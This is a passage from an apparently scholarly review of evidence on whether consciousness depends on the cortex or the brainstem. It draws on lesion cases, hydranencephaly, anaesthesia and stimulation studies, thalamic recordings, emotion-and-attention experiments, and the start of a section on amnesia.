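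Penfield and Jasper's patients all kept most of their cortex. Their operations showed that people can stay conscious without particular parts of it, but not that they could do without all of it. Snider and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, studied 171 cortical injuries, 16 of which had caused a prolonged loss of consciousness, 91 a brief loss and 64 none. They found no single place in the cortex where damage was associated with losing consciousness. We would expect this if consciousness arises in the brainstem, but also if it depends on many parts of the cortex that can compensate for one another.

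### Animals without a cortex

To find out whether consciousness needs any cortex at all, someone has to remove the whole of it. Solms notes that when nineteenth-century experimenters did this to animals, the animals did not fall into a coma. They woke up and moved about, but no longer seemed to remember anything. Solms draws a simple conclusion:

1. If a structure performs a function, destroying the structure ends the function.
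2. Destroying the cortex doesn't end consciousness.
3. So consciousness is not a function of the cortex.

The first premise has exceptions, since another structure can sometimes take over. The second is the controversial one, because the evidence for it comes from the animals' behavior.

Coppola has collected this evidence in more detail. Rats without a cortex groom themselves, mate and look after their young, and they play almost as other rats do. They can learn simple associations but not harder ones, and they tend not to hoard food. Kittens without a cortex are indistinguishable from ordinary kittens for the first month. As they grow up they play, mate and show emotion, though their social behaviour becomes increasingly odd. They see poorly and are at least as aggressive as other cats.

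Young brains can reorganise themselves, so if an animal loses its cortex at birth, the structures underneath may take on functions they don't normally have, perhaps including whatever the cortex does to produce experience. Coppola answers that animals that lose the cortex as adults behave in much the same way. They still show fear, anger and curiosity, and some seek out human company, although most reports agree that signs of joy disappear. Rats that lose the cortex at birth do perform better at some things, such as caring for their young, so reorganisation explains part of what they can do, but it can't easily explain all of it.

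Monkeys depend more on the cortex than rats do, and the evidence from them is poor. In 1914 Johann Paul Karplus and Alois Kreidl described seven monkeys that survived for more than a day after losing both hemispheres. The monkeys slept and woke, and gave cries of pain, often with no expression on their faces. One lived for 26 days and could walk, hop and scratch itself before it died of dysentery. But some of the monkeys still had scraps of cortex, and most did best the day after the operation and then declined. In a later experiment on two adult macaques, one could stand up and walk, though cautiously because it was blind, while the other needed help.

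These experiments show that a mammal can do a surprising amount without a cortex. Coppola acknowledges that the animals could have been behaving mechanically, without experiencing anything, but thinks it simpler to suppose that an animal that looks frightened is frightened.

### Children born with little or no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a sac of fluid replaces all or nearly all of the cerebral hemispheres. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014) note in *Hydranencephaly* that the midbrain is usually intact. Doctors have typically told parents that a child with this condition will be in a permanent vegetative state.

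In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children about whom neurologists had said this with complete certainty. Their carers had become attached to them and given them a relatively normal upbringing. According to Coppola, the children played with toys and could tell them apart, preferred some kinds of music, and became anxious around strangers. Shewmon and colleagues thought the prognosis tends to be self-fulfilling, because people give little stimulation to a child they don't expect to respond.

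Solms quotes at length from Merker, who wanted to learn more about how such children behave at home. Merker joined an internet group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their e-mails, and saved about 1,200 informative ones. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, including visits to Disney World, and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old.

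Merker reports that they smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, cried or arched their backs when they were not. When an adult they knew played with them, their response could build from smiles to giggles to great excitement. They had favourite toys, tunes and videos, and seemed to expect them at the usual time of day. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, or pressed a switch to start a toy, and then looked pleased.

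Merker gave particular weight to the children's absence seizures, short spells in which a person stops responding. Parents easily recognised these seizures and could tell when they ended. One description was that a child was "off talking with the angels". Merker took this as a sign that the children were normally conscious and that the seizures interrupted their consciousness.

Other carers confirm part of this account. In a survey of more than 100 carers cited by Coppola, 91% said the child recognised family members, but the same proportion said the child did not show where a pain was. Parents who saw only what they hoped to see would probably not have given such different answers. But they were not neutral observers, and the families who join support groups may well be those whose children respond most.

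All four children Shewmon described had some remaining cortex, which could have produced their behavior. Coppola replies that the cortex remaining in this condition is highly abnormal and may not work at all. Whether it works would matter less if there were a clear case of a child with no cortex who behaved as these children did.

Coppola found one candidate, a girl whom Pavone and colleagues had described when she was three. Brain scans showed no cortex. Her doctors told Coppola that she was not in a vegetative state, recognised her mother's voice, cried and laughed, and "definitely felt emotions". These are impressions the doctors shared privately, not test results, and a scan can miss small pieces of tissue.

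In another, older case, an autopsy found no neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. The child had been in a vegetative state with rigid limbs, but turned its head and made sounds when apparently uncomfortable, and could learn from sensory rewards. The evidence that the cortex was missing is therefore stronger for this child, who showed fewer signs of awareness than the other child.

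### Whether the behaviour shows experience

LeDoux, in *What the functions of consciousness are* (2025), argues that Merker showed only that the children have creature consciousness, not that any of their mental states are conscious. He thinks behaviour is good evidence of experience only if it is a kind that depends on conscious control. Reflexes and instincts don't qualify, since people can have them without the feelings that usually go with them. Learned and flexible behaviour is better evidence, but some thinking is unconscious too. The best evidence is what people say, and these children can't speak.

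LeDoux's argument is a fair reply to the smiling and crying. It is less convincing about a child who kicks a trinket to hear the noise, although such learning might not require consciousness either. The argument also applies to the seizures. LeDoux grants that the children are responsive, and the seizures interrupt that responsiveness, so Merker needs another reason to think they interrupt experience as well.

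But LeDoux hasn't shown that the children feel nothing, and doesn't claim to. No creature without language could pass his test, so failing it is very little evidence that a creature has no feelings. He says he is confident about other people's experiences because, unless they have a brain disorder, their brains are like his. He can't use that reason for children with hydranencephaly, but its absence isn't evidence that they have no feelings.

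The philosopher Matthias Michel goes further. He told Scientific American, in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, that even experiencing a dim light would require something like a cortex. He points out that people with blindsight respond to things they say they can't see, and suggests that a great deal of behaviour is unconscious. Perhaps everything that children with hydranencephaly do is unconscious too.

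The comparison is imperfect because people with blindsight usually have to be asked to guess, whereas some of the children begin an activity themselves. Blindsight is also a loss of conscious vision, and Solms's claim is about feelings. Solms, who has also spent time with such children, told the magazine that we have the same evidence that they are not zombies as we have for a pet dog or cat. But part of our evidence about dogs and cats is that their brains are built like ours, including the cortex, and the question is whether the cortex matters.

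People on the two sides therefore accept the same observations and disagree about what they mean. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, describe this as a general problem. There is no agreed way to measure consciousness, so researchers have to interpret behaviour using concepts that their theories define differently. Michel did say he would think again, and be "blown away", if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex got it back when researchers stimulated deeper brain structures.

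Coppola tentatively concludes that structures below the cortex, together with the body and its surroundings, are enough for behaviour that suggests basic experiences such as pain, and probably enough for the experiences themselves. He thinks more complicated experiences would still need the cortex. This is a reasonable reading, and a good reason to give these children pain relief and company. But the review offers little to persuade anyone who already doubts that such behaviour requires experience.

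### Patients who are awake but seem unaware

Boly and colleagues stress that consciousness is absent in vegetative patients with widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus, even when the brainstem is active. This is the main lesion evidence against Merker and Solms, because adults who lost the use of the cortex should still have feelings if a working brainstem were enough for experience.

*Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage...?* (Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues, 2007) gives two common causes of this condition. A lack of oxygen, for example when the heart stops, can kill cells throughout the cortex. A violent blow to the head can tear the long fibres that connect the cortex to the rest of the brain, cutting it off even where its cells survive.

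Boly and colleagues report that among patients with head injuries, 98% of those still in a vegetative state after a year had damage to the back part of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. About half of the patients had frontal damage early on, but it did not predict who would recover. They take this as a sign that the posterior cortex matters more than the frontal cortex. The corpus callosum itself can't be essential to consciousness, since patients have remained conscious after surgeons cut it to treat epilepsy. Damage there is probably a sign that fibres have torn in many other places.

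Coppola replies that none of these patients has lost only the cortex. A lack of oxygen or a poison in the blood affects the whole brain, so there may be hidden damage below the cortex. He cites a standard medical textbook, according to which there is surprisingly little evidence that destroying the cortex alone causes a disorder of consciousness. The diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness doesn't help settle this, because it describes how a patient behaves. *Different diseases, same circuits* points out that it doesn't correspond to a definite pattern of damage.

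The diagnosis is also sometimes wrong, since some patients who receive it can imagine playing tennis when asked. These patients offer little support for Merker and Solms's view, because they must have enough working cortex to understand the instruction. A patient who had lost nearly all of the cortex might have simple feelings, such as discomfort, but be unable to pass this kind of test.

Another difficulty is that damage in one place can stop an undamaged structure from working. Coppola describes an example called the Sprague effect. After losing visual cortex, an animal may stop responding to things it should be able to see. If the experimenter then damages one of the superior colliculi, a pair of structures in the brainstem that help to direct the eyes, some of the animal's vision comes back. Apparently the colliculi could have guided the animal all along, but losing their usual signals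 from the cortex had upset the balance between them.

Feelings could be affected similarly. An adult's brainstem has worked with the cortex for decades, so suddenly losing the cortex might silence brainstem circuits that could have supported experience if they had developed without it. This would explain why a child with hydranencephaly can seem livelier than an adult in a vegetative state. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the cortex could instead say that the child is no more conscious than the adult but has better reflexes. Coma calls for the same caution, because a small brainstem injury can put a healthy cortex out of action.

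### People without an insula or an amygdala

Adults who lose parts of the brain involved in emotion can usually still talk, so researchers can ask them what they feel. Their reports meet LeDoux's standard, which children with hydranencephaly can't meet.

Some neuroscientists have proposed that the insula is the source of all human feelings. In 2013 Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a man who had lost the insula on both sides to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. He still had every kind of feeling they looked for, both bodily feelings and emotions. Solms and Panksepp quote an interview in which he said he had a sense of self. When the interviewer asked what he would say if told he was not there, he answered that the interviewer must have gone blind and deaf.

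Carissa Philippi and colleagues reported in 2012 on another man who had survived the same infection. He had extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex, which researchers had linked to self-awareness. He also had severe amnesia, because the damage included the region around the hippocampus. He still recognised himself, could distinguish his own actions from other people's, had a stable idea of his own personality, and could judge his own mental abilities. So he had reflective self-consciousness as well as a basic sense of himself, although his memory of his life had gaps.

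Justin Feinstein and colleagues later tested the same man's response to pain. Brain scans of healthy people in pain regularly show activity in the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, and many researchers had thought this activity makes pain unpleasant. The man had lost most of all three areas. Yet he said the pain was unpleasant, and his face, voice, movements and bodily reactions were consistent with this. At times he reacted more strongly than other people do. Feinstein and colleagues suggested these areas help keep pain under control.

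One clear case of someone who suffers pain without an insula is enough to show that pain doesn't require one, though one or two patients are far too few to establish what usually happens in the brain. More serious doubts concern how complete the damage was and what the rest of the brain had learned to do in the years after the infection. Both men also had a good deal of cortex left, including areas that receive signals from the body. Damasio takes the cases as evidence that feeling first arises in the brainstem, but they are equally compatible with the view that feelings depend on the cortex as a whole.

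The best-known patient without a working amygdala is a woman called S.M., who lost it on both sides to a rare genetic disease. She shows little or no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked her and twin sisters with the same kind of damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three women had panic attacks, compared with only three of 12 people with undamaged brains.

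So people can feel fear, and even panic, without an amygdala, as LeDoux and Brown would predict. The result also fits Solms's view that the feeling of suffocation comes from the brainstem's monitoring of the body. The amygdala seems to matter more for recognising dangers in the outside world. It is hard to say from only three patients whether losing the amygdala also makes panic worse.

None of these people had lost affect, so their cases can't show whether someone could be conscious without it.

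### Awake without the will to act

Patients with *akinetic mutism* lie awake and follow visitors with their eyes, but they hardly move or speak and don't respond to commands. The condition can follow damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, especially the anterior cingulate. Boly and colleagues report that patients who recover typically say they were conscious and simply lacked the motivation to respond. In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who said after recovering that she had followed the conversations around her but had had nothing to say, and that nothing had mattered.

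Her case is a problem for the view that every experience feels good or bad. She remembered hearing conversations, which is good evidence that she was conscious at the time and that the wish to act on an experience is not part of the experience.

She may still have felt something. Someone with no wish to speak can still be uncomfortable, and "nothing mattered" might describe a flat mood as easily as no mood at all. In Panksepp's terms, she may have lost SEEKING and kept other kinds of affect. To tell whether such a patient still has feelings, a doctor would need to know whether the patient minds being hungry, cold or in pain, but a patient who doesn't answer questions can report this only after recovering.

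## Stimulating, anaesthetising and recording from the brain

Brain damage is usually permanent and rarely affects only one structure. Experimenters who stimulate a working brain, or drug a small part of it, can choose the location and compare what happens in the minutes before and after. They can also ask human subjects what changed. Recording from the brain is easier to do safely, but it shows only that some activity accompanies an experience, not that the experience depends on it.

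### Waking the cortex from the brainstem

In 1949 the anatomist Horace Magoun and the physiologist Giuseppe Moruzzi put electrodes into the brainstems of cats that were either anaesthetised or had a cut between the brain and the spinal cord. When a cat's EEG showed the large, slow waves of sleep, they sent rapid, weak pulses into the core of the brainstem. Small, fast waves like those of an alert animal then replaced the slow ones across the cortex. Barbara (2019), in *Horace Magoun et Giuseppe Moruzzi*, describes this as the discovery of circuits directly linked to vigilance and attention. These circuits are now called the reticular activating system.

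The newly discovered system ran separately from the sensory pathways. In later experiments, animals became drowsy when researchers destroyed its upper part, but not when they cut the sensory pathways and left the system intact. These findings counted against the idea, which many physiologists had assumed, that animals stay awake because signals from the senses keep the cortex busy.

*Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep*, a review of the classical work, reports that the system wakes both the cortex and the animal, but adds that later results complicated this picture. Grady and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on rats, in which a toxin destroyed nerve fibres that carry noradrenaline, one of the brain's arousing chemicals, from the brainstem to the cortex. Over the next week, some of the rats spent only 7% of their time actively awake, yet the experimenter could rouse them,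 and they then behaved more or less normally.

As with Bremer's cats, a wakeful rhythm in the cortex does not prove that the animal is experiencing anything. Moruzzi and Magoun had found a way to control the state of the whole cortex from the brainstem, which is how an enabling condition for consciousness would work.

### Why stimulating the cortex rarely hurts

When a surgeon stimulates the visual cortex of an awake patient, the patient sees flashes of light. Stimulating the auditory cortex makes the patient hear sounds. Pain is much harder to produce, even by stimulating areas that are active when people are in pain.

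Penfield got responses from 82 points on the insula in 36 patients during epilepsy surgery, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. Most were gut responses, such as nausea, or movements and sensations elsewhere in the body, such as tingling and warmth. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues published a much larger analysis of 164 consecutive patients who had electrodes inside their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Of 4,160 stimulations of the cortex, only 60 (1.4%) caused pain. All 60 were in one area, made up of the back of the insula and the cortex folded over it.

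Marshall Devor, a pain researcher in Jerusalem, thinks that such findings show where pain arises. Devor (2007), in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness*, put the case briefly, and Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, extended it to consciousness. Their argument is roughly:

1. Stimulating the cortex can make people see, hear or feel a touch, but it almost never makes them feel pain.
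2. Epileptic seizures in the cortex rarely begin with pain.
3. Damage to the cortex does not abolish pain.
4. So the activity that constitutes pain probably occurs below the cortex.
5. Pain is as clear a case of conscious experience as there is.
6. So at least some conscious experience arises below the cortex.

Feinstein's patient still found pain unpleasant after losing most of the insula and the anterior cingulate. This supports premise 3, though much of his cortex remained.

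The figure of 1.4% makes premise 1 look stronger than it is. Many of the electrodes were in places that nobody connects with pain, and stimulating most of the cortex doesn't produce flashes of light either. All the painful stimulations were in one small area, so the cortex does seem to have a place where pain can start. In Devor's favour, stimulating the anterior cingulate caused no pain, although scans regularly show activity there when people are hurt. But pain may depend on several areas working together in a pattern that one electrode can't reproduce.

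A second difficulty comes from Baron and Devor's own view that the cortex evolved to supply information to a generator of consciousness that already existed below it. If so, stimulating the visual cortex produces a flash only because a signal travels down to the generator, and the experience doesn't happen where the stimulation works. The lack of pain would then show that signals about an injury can reach the generator without passing through the cortex, but it wouldn't show where the generator is.

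In 1969 the neurosurgeon Blaine Nashold and colleagues reported that stimulating the midbrain, deep in the brain, caused pain and fear in awake patients. Devor would expect this, but so would someone who thinks that the midbrain passes signals to the cortex and the feeling arises there.

### An anaesthetic in one small area

Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, think many anaesthetics work mainly through a small group of cells in the brainstem. The usual explanation of general anaesthesia, which they call the "wet-blanket" hypothesis, is that the drug spreads through the blood and dampens activity everywhere until the cortex can no longer support experience.

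The evidence began with Devor and Zalkind (2001), in *Reversible analgesia, atonia, and loss of consciousness on bilateral intracerebral microinjection*. They used fine implanted tubes to inject tiny amounts of pentobarbital, a barbiturate anaesthetic, at a grid of points covering the whole brain in rats. At one site, the injections made the rats go limp and stop responding to pain, as they would under surgical anaesthesia. They concluded that the site apparently contains a "switch" for activity in both the cortex and the spinal cord.

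The site is in the tegmentum, where the midbrain meets the pons, and Devor's group named it the *mesopontine tegmental anaesthesia area*, or MPTA. In a rat it measures about 1 by 1.5 by 2 millimetres, and injections less than a millimetre outside it have no effect. Baron and Devor report that injecting 10 nanolitres on one side is enough to anaesthetise a rat, and they calculate that this amount reaches at most about 1,900 neurons. The anaesthesia begins within a minute or two, too soon for the drug to have spread to the cortex. The same dose has no effect when injected into a vein.

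Other laboratories have repeated the result with barbiturates. One of them could not repeat it with propofol, a common surgical anaesthetic, although its rats did react less to pain. Baron and Devor can't explain the failure, but say propofol has consistently worked in their own laboratory.

Destroying the MPTA doesn't put rats in a coma, which it should if the area kept them conscious. Rats without an MPTA sleep less than usual and need nearly lethal doses of pentobarbital or propofol before they lose the reflex of turning themselves upright. Temporarily silencing the area with a local anaesthetic doesn't make rats unconscious either.

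Baron and Devor propose that small inhibitory cells in the area normally hold back a second group of cells, which they call "effector neurons". In their account, pentobarbital quiets the inhibitory cells, so the effector neurons begin to fire and suppress activity in the cortex and spinal cord. To test this, the laboratory gave the effector neurons an artificial receptor, so that a drug with almost no other effect would excite them. The drug then worked as an anaesthetic. When the receptor instead made the drug inhibit the neurons, the drug had no obvious effect.

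Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-of-consciousness*, traced the area's natural connections and found many inhibitory neurons that send fibres to it. The area presumably evolved for a function other than surgical anaesthesia. Damage to it also changes sleep and makes rats harder to knock out with carbon dioxide, so it may be involved whenever an animal loses consciousness.

The MPTA can't be the only route to anaesthesia, because ketamine, an anaesthetic that acts on different receptors, works just as well in rats without an MPTA. It is also unclear what the injected rats experience. Their EEG alternates between the slow waves of deep sleep and a pattern like that of REM sleep, so they might be dreaming some of the time. Even in people, lying still is not a reliable sign of unconsciousness, since some surgical patients are briefly aware under anaesthetic and remember nothing afterwards.

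### The Brainstem Theory of Consciousness

In August 2026, Devor and Mark Baron combined the evidence from pain, anaesthesia and brain damage into what they call the Brainstem Theory of Consciousness, published in *The Neuroscientist*. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, explains that they place the origin of "raw sentience", or the "me inside", in an ancient structure beneath the cortex that also acts as a gatekeeper for attention. Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, reports that they take it as a further clue that pain has no area of cortex of its own, whereas sight and hearing have well-defined ones.

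An earlier paper, *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (Baron, Minert and Devor, 2025), suggests why pain might have come first. Recognising a predator by sight takes a great deal of processing, but according to the paper, the message of pain, to fight or flee, is available at the first connection in the central nervous system. An animal with hardly any cortex could therefore have used it. This explains how pain could have been useful early on, but not why the message had to hurt, since a simple reflex would also make an injured animal flee.

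Devor and Baron say they are explaining phenomenal consciousness, but they use the term differently from Block. In Block's sense, the harsh sound of the horn is phenomenally conscious. In Dolan's account of the theory, sights and sounds belong to access consciousness, and "phenomenal consciousness" is the sense of being present that remains when people close their eyes and cover their ears. This is closer to Zahavi's minimal self. The exercise doesn't isolate this sense very well, because someone doing it still has thoughts and can feel the chair. Pain isn't an obvious guide to it either, because a pain in the foot is a particular experience that comes and goes while the person remains conscious.

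Most neuroscientists would reply that being able to switch consciousness on or off from the brainstem doesn't show that consciousness arises there. In their view the brainstem only enables consciousness, and is "merely a power supply" for the cortex, as Scientific American puts it.

Baron and Devor likewise stressed in 2023 that the MPTA is not the "center of consciousness", because a rat can be conscious without it. Their explanation of how it works even seems to favour the opposing view, that consciousness needs the cortex, because they propose that the effector neurons end consciousness by suppressing the cortex. Baron and Devor could answer that the same neurons probably also suppress the brainstem's own arousal system, and that experience ends there. The injections affect both the cortex and the arousal system, so they can't show which loss ends consciousness.

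### A test of two theories of the cortex

According to Dolan, one reason to look beyond the cortex is that the two best-known cortical theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, did badly in a joint test. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of each theory and researchers committed to neither, published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Before collecting the data, the group agreed on the experiment, each theory's predictions and how to interpret the possible results.

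The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to respond only to a few target images, so the researchers could also study images that people saw clearly but did nothing about. Some participants lay in an fMRI scanner. Others had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and a smaller group were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

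| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what people see? | The prefrontal cortex, among other areas | The posterior cortex, with nothing useful added by the prefrontal cortex | Both regions carried information about the type of image. The prefrontal cortex carried little about some other features, such as which way a face was turned. |
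| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | As long as the image is visible | Some posterior areas stayed active for as long as the image was there. There was generally no burst when it disappeared. |
| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Areas within the posterior cortex, for as long as the image is visible | Frontal and early visual areas synchronised. There was no lasting synchrony within the posterior cortex. |

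The missing second burst is a problem for workspace theory, because the image's disappearance should have entered the workspace as a new event. A supporter could say that people didn't consciously notice images disappearing when they had no reason to, but the theory's supporters had agreed to the prediction. The missing synchrony is probably worse for integrated information theory because it concerns integration, though the theory's supporters can question whether synchrony was a good measure of integration.

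These failures don't support the brainstem theory, because the experiment tested predictions about the cortex and a rival theory needs successful predictions of its own. The experiment was also limited in what it could show about all three theories, because participants saw every image clearly and it could only compare one conscious experience with another. It could show how the brain represents a face for a second and a half, but not why seeing the face is conscious.

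### Recording from and stimulating the thalamus

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded from several parts of the thalamus and from the prefrontal cortex to compare seeing a pattern with not seeing it. Their five patients had electrodes deep in their brains as part of an experimental treatment for severe headaches. The pattern was so faint that the patients saw it only some of the time, and they moved their eyes to report whether they had seen it.

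When patients saw the pattern, activity changed earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar and medial thalamus than in the prefrontal cortex or ventral thalamus. Slow rhythms in the intralaminar and medial thalamus also seemed to drive the prefrontal activity. Fang and colleagues concluded that these parts of the thalamus act as a gate for conscious perception.

This is evidence against the idea that awareness of a sight begins in the prefrontal cortex, but it comes from five people. The team didn't record from the posterior cortex, where activity might have changed even earlier. The patients also reported on every trial, so some of the difference could come from noticing and deciding. A recording also can't show that the thalamus caused the patients to see the pattern.

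Stimulating a brain area provides evidence of what it causes. In *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026) studied 30 epilepsy patients at Stanford who had electrodes in the middle of the thalamus, in or near the mediodorsal nucleus. Of the 12 who received stimulation at 50 pulses a second, 11 noticed a change in their experience. They mostly described emotions and sensations in the gut or elsewhere in the body, often unpleasant, rather than the distorted sense of self that stimulating some other brain areas can cause.

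Pantis and colleagues also stimulated the sites with single pulses, one every two seconds, and recorded the responses elsewhere in the brain to find out what the sites were connected to. The mid-thalamus had strong connections with the insula, the cingulate cortex, other prefrontal areas and the inner part of the temporal lobe. Some of these areas affected the thalamus more strongly than it affected them.

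Those connections make it hard to say where the unpleasant feelings arose. Stimulating a structure below the cortex produced them much more readily than stimulating the cortex produces pain, as Devor might have expected, but the current could have acted through the insula or the cingulate. The results are also hard to reconcile with Fang's. If the medial thalamus is a gate for seeing, we might expect stimulating it to change what people see, but these patients mostly reported changes in how they felt. Perhaps the electrodes reached different cells, or the effect on vision is noticeable only when something is barely visible.

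### Emotional words and faces

If emotion affects consciousness, people should notice emotional things more easily than neutral ones. Psychologists have tested this with the *attentional blink*. Volunteers watch words flash by at about ten a second and have to report the two printed in green. They often miss the second green word if it comes within about half a second of the first.

In 2001 Adam Anderson and Elizabeth Phelps found that healthy volunteers missed the second word less often when it was unpleasant and arousing than when it was neutral. A patient with damage to both amygdalas showed no such advantage, and neither did patients who had had their left amygdala surgically removed. These patients understood that the words were unpleasant and could still see and report words, so losing the amygdala took away only the extra help that emotion usually gives.

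Anderson later found that people also notice pleasant words more easily if the words are arousing enough, so the advantage isn't limited to threatening words. The amygdala's role is less certain. In 2011 Dominik Bach and colleagues tested two patients with damage to both amygdalas who still noticed emotional words more easily than neutral ones. The brain may have several ways of giving emotional words priority, especially if the damage develops slowly.

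Emotion can also make people miss things they are looking for. In 2005 Steven Most and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a rotated picture in a rapid stream of landscapes and buildings. People often missed it when a gory or violent picture had appeared a fraction of a second earlier. The earlier picture had captured their attention, but they were no less conscious than before. This is good evidence against the idea that emotion simply increases consciousness.

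Researchers have argued for longer about experiments with faces. In *continuous flash suppression*, one eye sees a brightly coloured pattern that changes several times a second while the other sees a still picture, such as a face. People can take several seconds to notice the face. In 2007 Eunice Yang, David Zald and Randolph Blake found that people noticed fearful faces sooner than neutral or happy ones. The brain had apparently registered the fearful expression before the person was aware of the face.

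But the wide eyes of a fearful face also show more white, which creates more contrast. In 2013 Katie Gray and colleagues turned the faces upside down and reversed light and dark, as in a photographic negative. This made the expressions much harder to recognise but kept the differences in contrast. The fearful faces still broke through sooner, so the advantage can't depend on recognising the fear. Gray and colleagues concluded that simple features of the image were responsible.

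A better experiment would use the same picture for everyone and change only what it means. Surya Gayet and colleagues did something like this in 2016 by giving volunteers small electric shocks along with images of one colour but not another, then using both colours in the suppression task. People reported seeing the colour associated with shocks sooner. So threat probably has some effect, although the fearful faces are poor evidence of it. But people may have become aware of both colours equally fast and pressed the button more quickly for the threatening one.

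In all these experiments, people also became aware of neutral words, faces and colours. We would expect this if emotion only modulates awareness, though Solms and Damasio can still appeal to background feelings.

### Heartbeats before a faint image

Damasio's theory is about signals from the body, and the heart sends one with every beat. The brain's response to a single heartbeat is too small to pick out, so researchers average many recordings aligned to the heartbeat. They call the result a *heartbeat-evoked response*.

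In 2014 Hyeong-Dong Park, Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues used MEG to record from 17 volunteers who were trying to detect a very faint striped pattern. The pattern was the same each time, but people saw it on only some trials. Before it appeared, the anterior cingulate and part of the right parietal cortex responded differently to heartbeats on trials when people went on to see it than on trials when they missed it. Neither changes in the heartbeat itself nor the general excitability of the cortex explained this difference.

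Park and colleagues suggested that the brain's continuous mapping of the body may be the basis of having a point of view. If so, something bodily would be part of every experience. But we would also expect their result if the mapping were a modulator, because people remained conscious whether or not they saw the pattern.

A later experiment by Esra Al and colleagues makes the modulator reading more plausible. In 2020 they gave 37 volunteers electrical pulses to the finger that were just strong enough to feel. This time, a larger response to the heartbeat before a pulse went with worse detection. One explanation they offer is that attention shifts between the body's interior and the outside world. People also missed more pulses that arrived while the heart was contracting, but it seems unlikely that they became less conscious with each contraction.

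EEG responses to heartbeats may still help show whether a person is conscious. In 2021 Diego Candia-Rivera and colleagues found that these responses helped distinguish minimally conscious patients from patients with unresponsive wakefulness. But a brain with less damage is likely to respond more normally to many things, including heartbeats, so the responses could be a useful sign of consciousness without being part of it.

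### Being conscious at all and being conscious of something

The volunteers were awake throughout the experiments with words, faces and heartbeats, as was everyone in the *Nature* study and in Fang's. Those results are therefore about what people were conscious of, and how easily they became conscious of it. In the experiments with cats, rats and anaesthetics, by contrast, the animal's whole condition changed. These experiments bear on whether an animal is conscious at all, but only by showing that small parts of the brainstem can control whether it is awake.

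Studies have linked the thalamus to both the level of consciousness and its content. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated one of its intralaminar nuclei in anaesthetised macaques at 50 pulses a second. The monkeys opened their eyes and began to move and respond while the anaesthetic was still running, then became unresponsive again soon after the stimulation stopped. In Fang's patients, who were already awake, intralaminar activity accompanied seeing a faint pattern. Researchers therefore can't simply divide the brain into regions that control the level of consciousness and regions that supply its content.

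Emotion may also have two roles. A current in the thalamus made Pantis's patients feel unpleasant emotions, and they were conscious of the emotion itself. In the attentional blink, a word's frightening meaning affects whether people become conscious of the word, even if they feel no fear when they read it.

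## Amnesia: what remains when memory fails

The patients in Fang's study had to remember whether they had seen the faint pattern for long enough to report it with their eyes. Nearly every test of consciousness relies on memory in this way. Some theorists go further and think that having an experience is itself a kind of remembering. If experience depends on memory for events, people who forget everything within a few minutes should have lost much of their consciousness. Many of these people can still talk, so neurologists can ask them what they experience.

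### Kinds of memory and kinds of consciousness

The driver uses several kinds of memory on her way home. *Working memory* holds a small amount of information for a short time, such as the turning her passenger has just asked her to take. *Semantic memory* is knowledge of facts and concepts, such as the fact that a red light means stop. *Episodic memory* is memory for particular events, like her accident at nineteen. *Procedural memory* consists of skills and habits, such as changing gear, that she can use without being able to explain how she does them.

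The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the contrast between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, illustrates it with someone who learns that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela while drinking coffee in a café there. The person may soon forget the visit to the café (episodic memory) but remember the fact about Venezuela (semantic memory) for life.

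In 1985 Tulving matched three of these kinds of memory with three kinds of consciousness.

| Memory | Consciousness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | *Autonoetic*, or "self-knowing": awareness of oneself across time | The driver relives the accident as something that happened to her. |
| Semantic | *Noetic*, or "knowing": awareness of facts and concepts | She knows that she had an accident at nineteen. |
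| Procedural | *Anoetic*, or "not knowing": awareness confined to the present moment | She feels the car slow down as she brakes. |

The last pairing is puzzling, because psychologists define procedural memory as memory that people don't consciously experience. LeDoux answers that anoetic consciousness is a tacit kind of experience, like a gut feeling or a word on the tip of one's tongue. Vandekerckhove, Bulnes and Panksepp (2014), in *The Emergence of Primary Anoetic Consciousness in Episodic Memory*, also count hunger, fear and simple perception as anoetic. They think people experience only the results of learning, not the brain mechanisms that produce it. On their account, a patient could lose the other two kinds of consciousness and still feel hungry or afraid.

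### H.M. and K.C.

In the 1950s a surgeon removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, from a man with epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. Afterwards H.M. could not form lasting new memories of events. His general intelligence remained normal, according to *Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease*. In *Memory and Consciousness*, Madan (2023) treats it as uncontroversial that he was still conscious.

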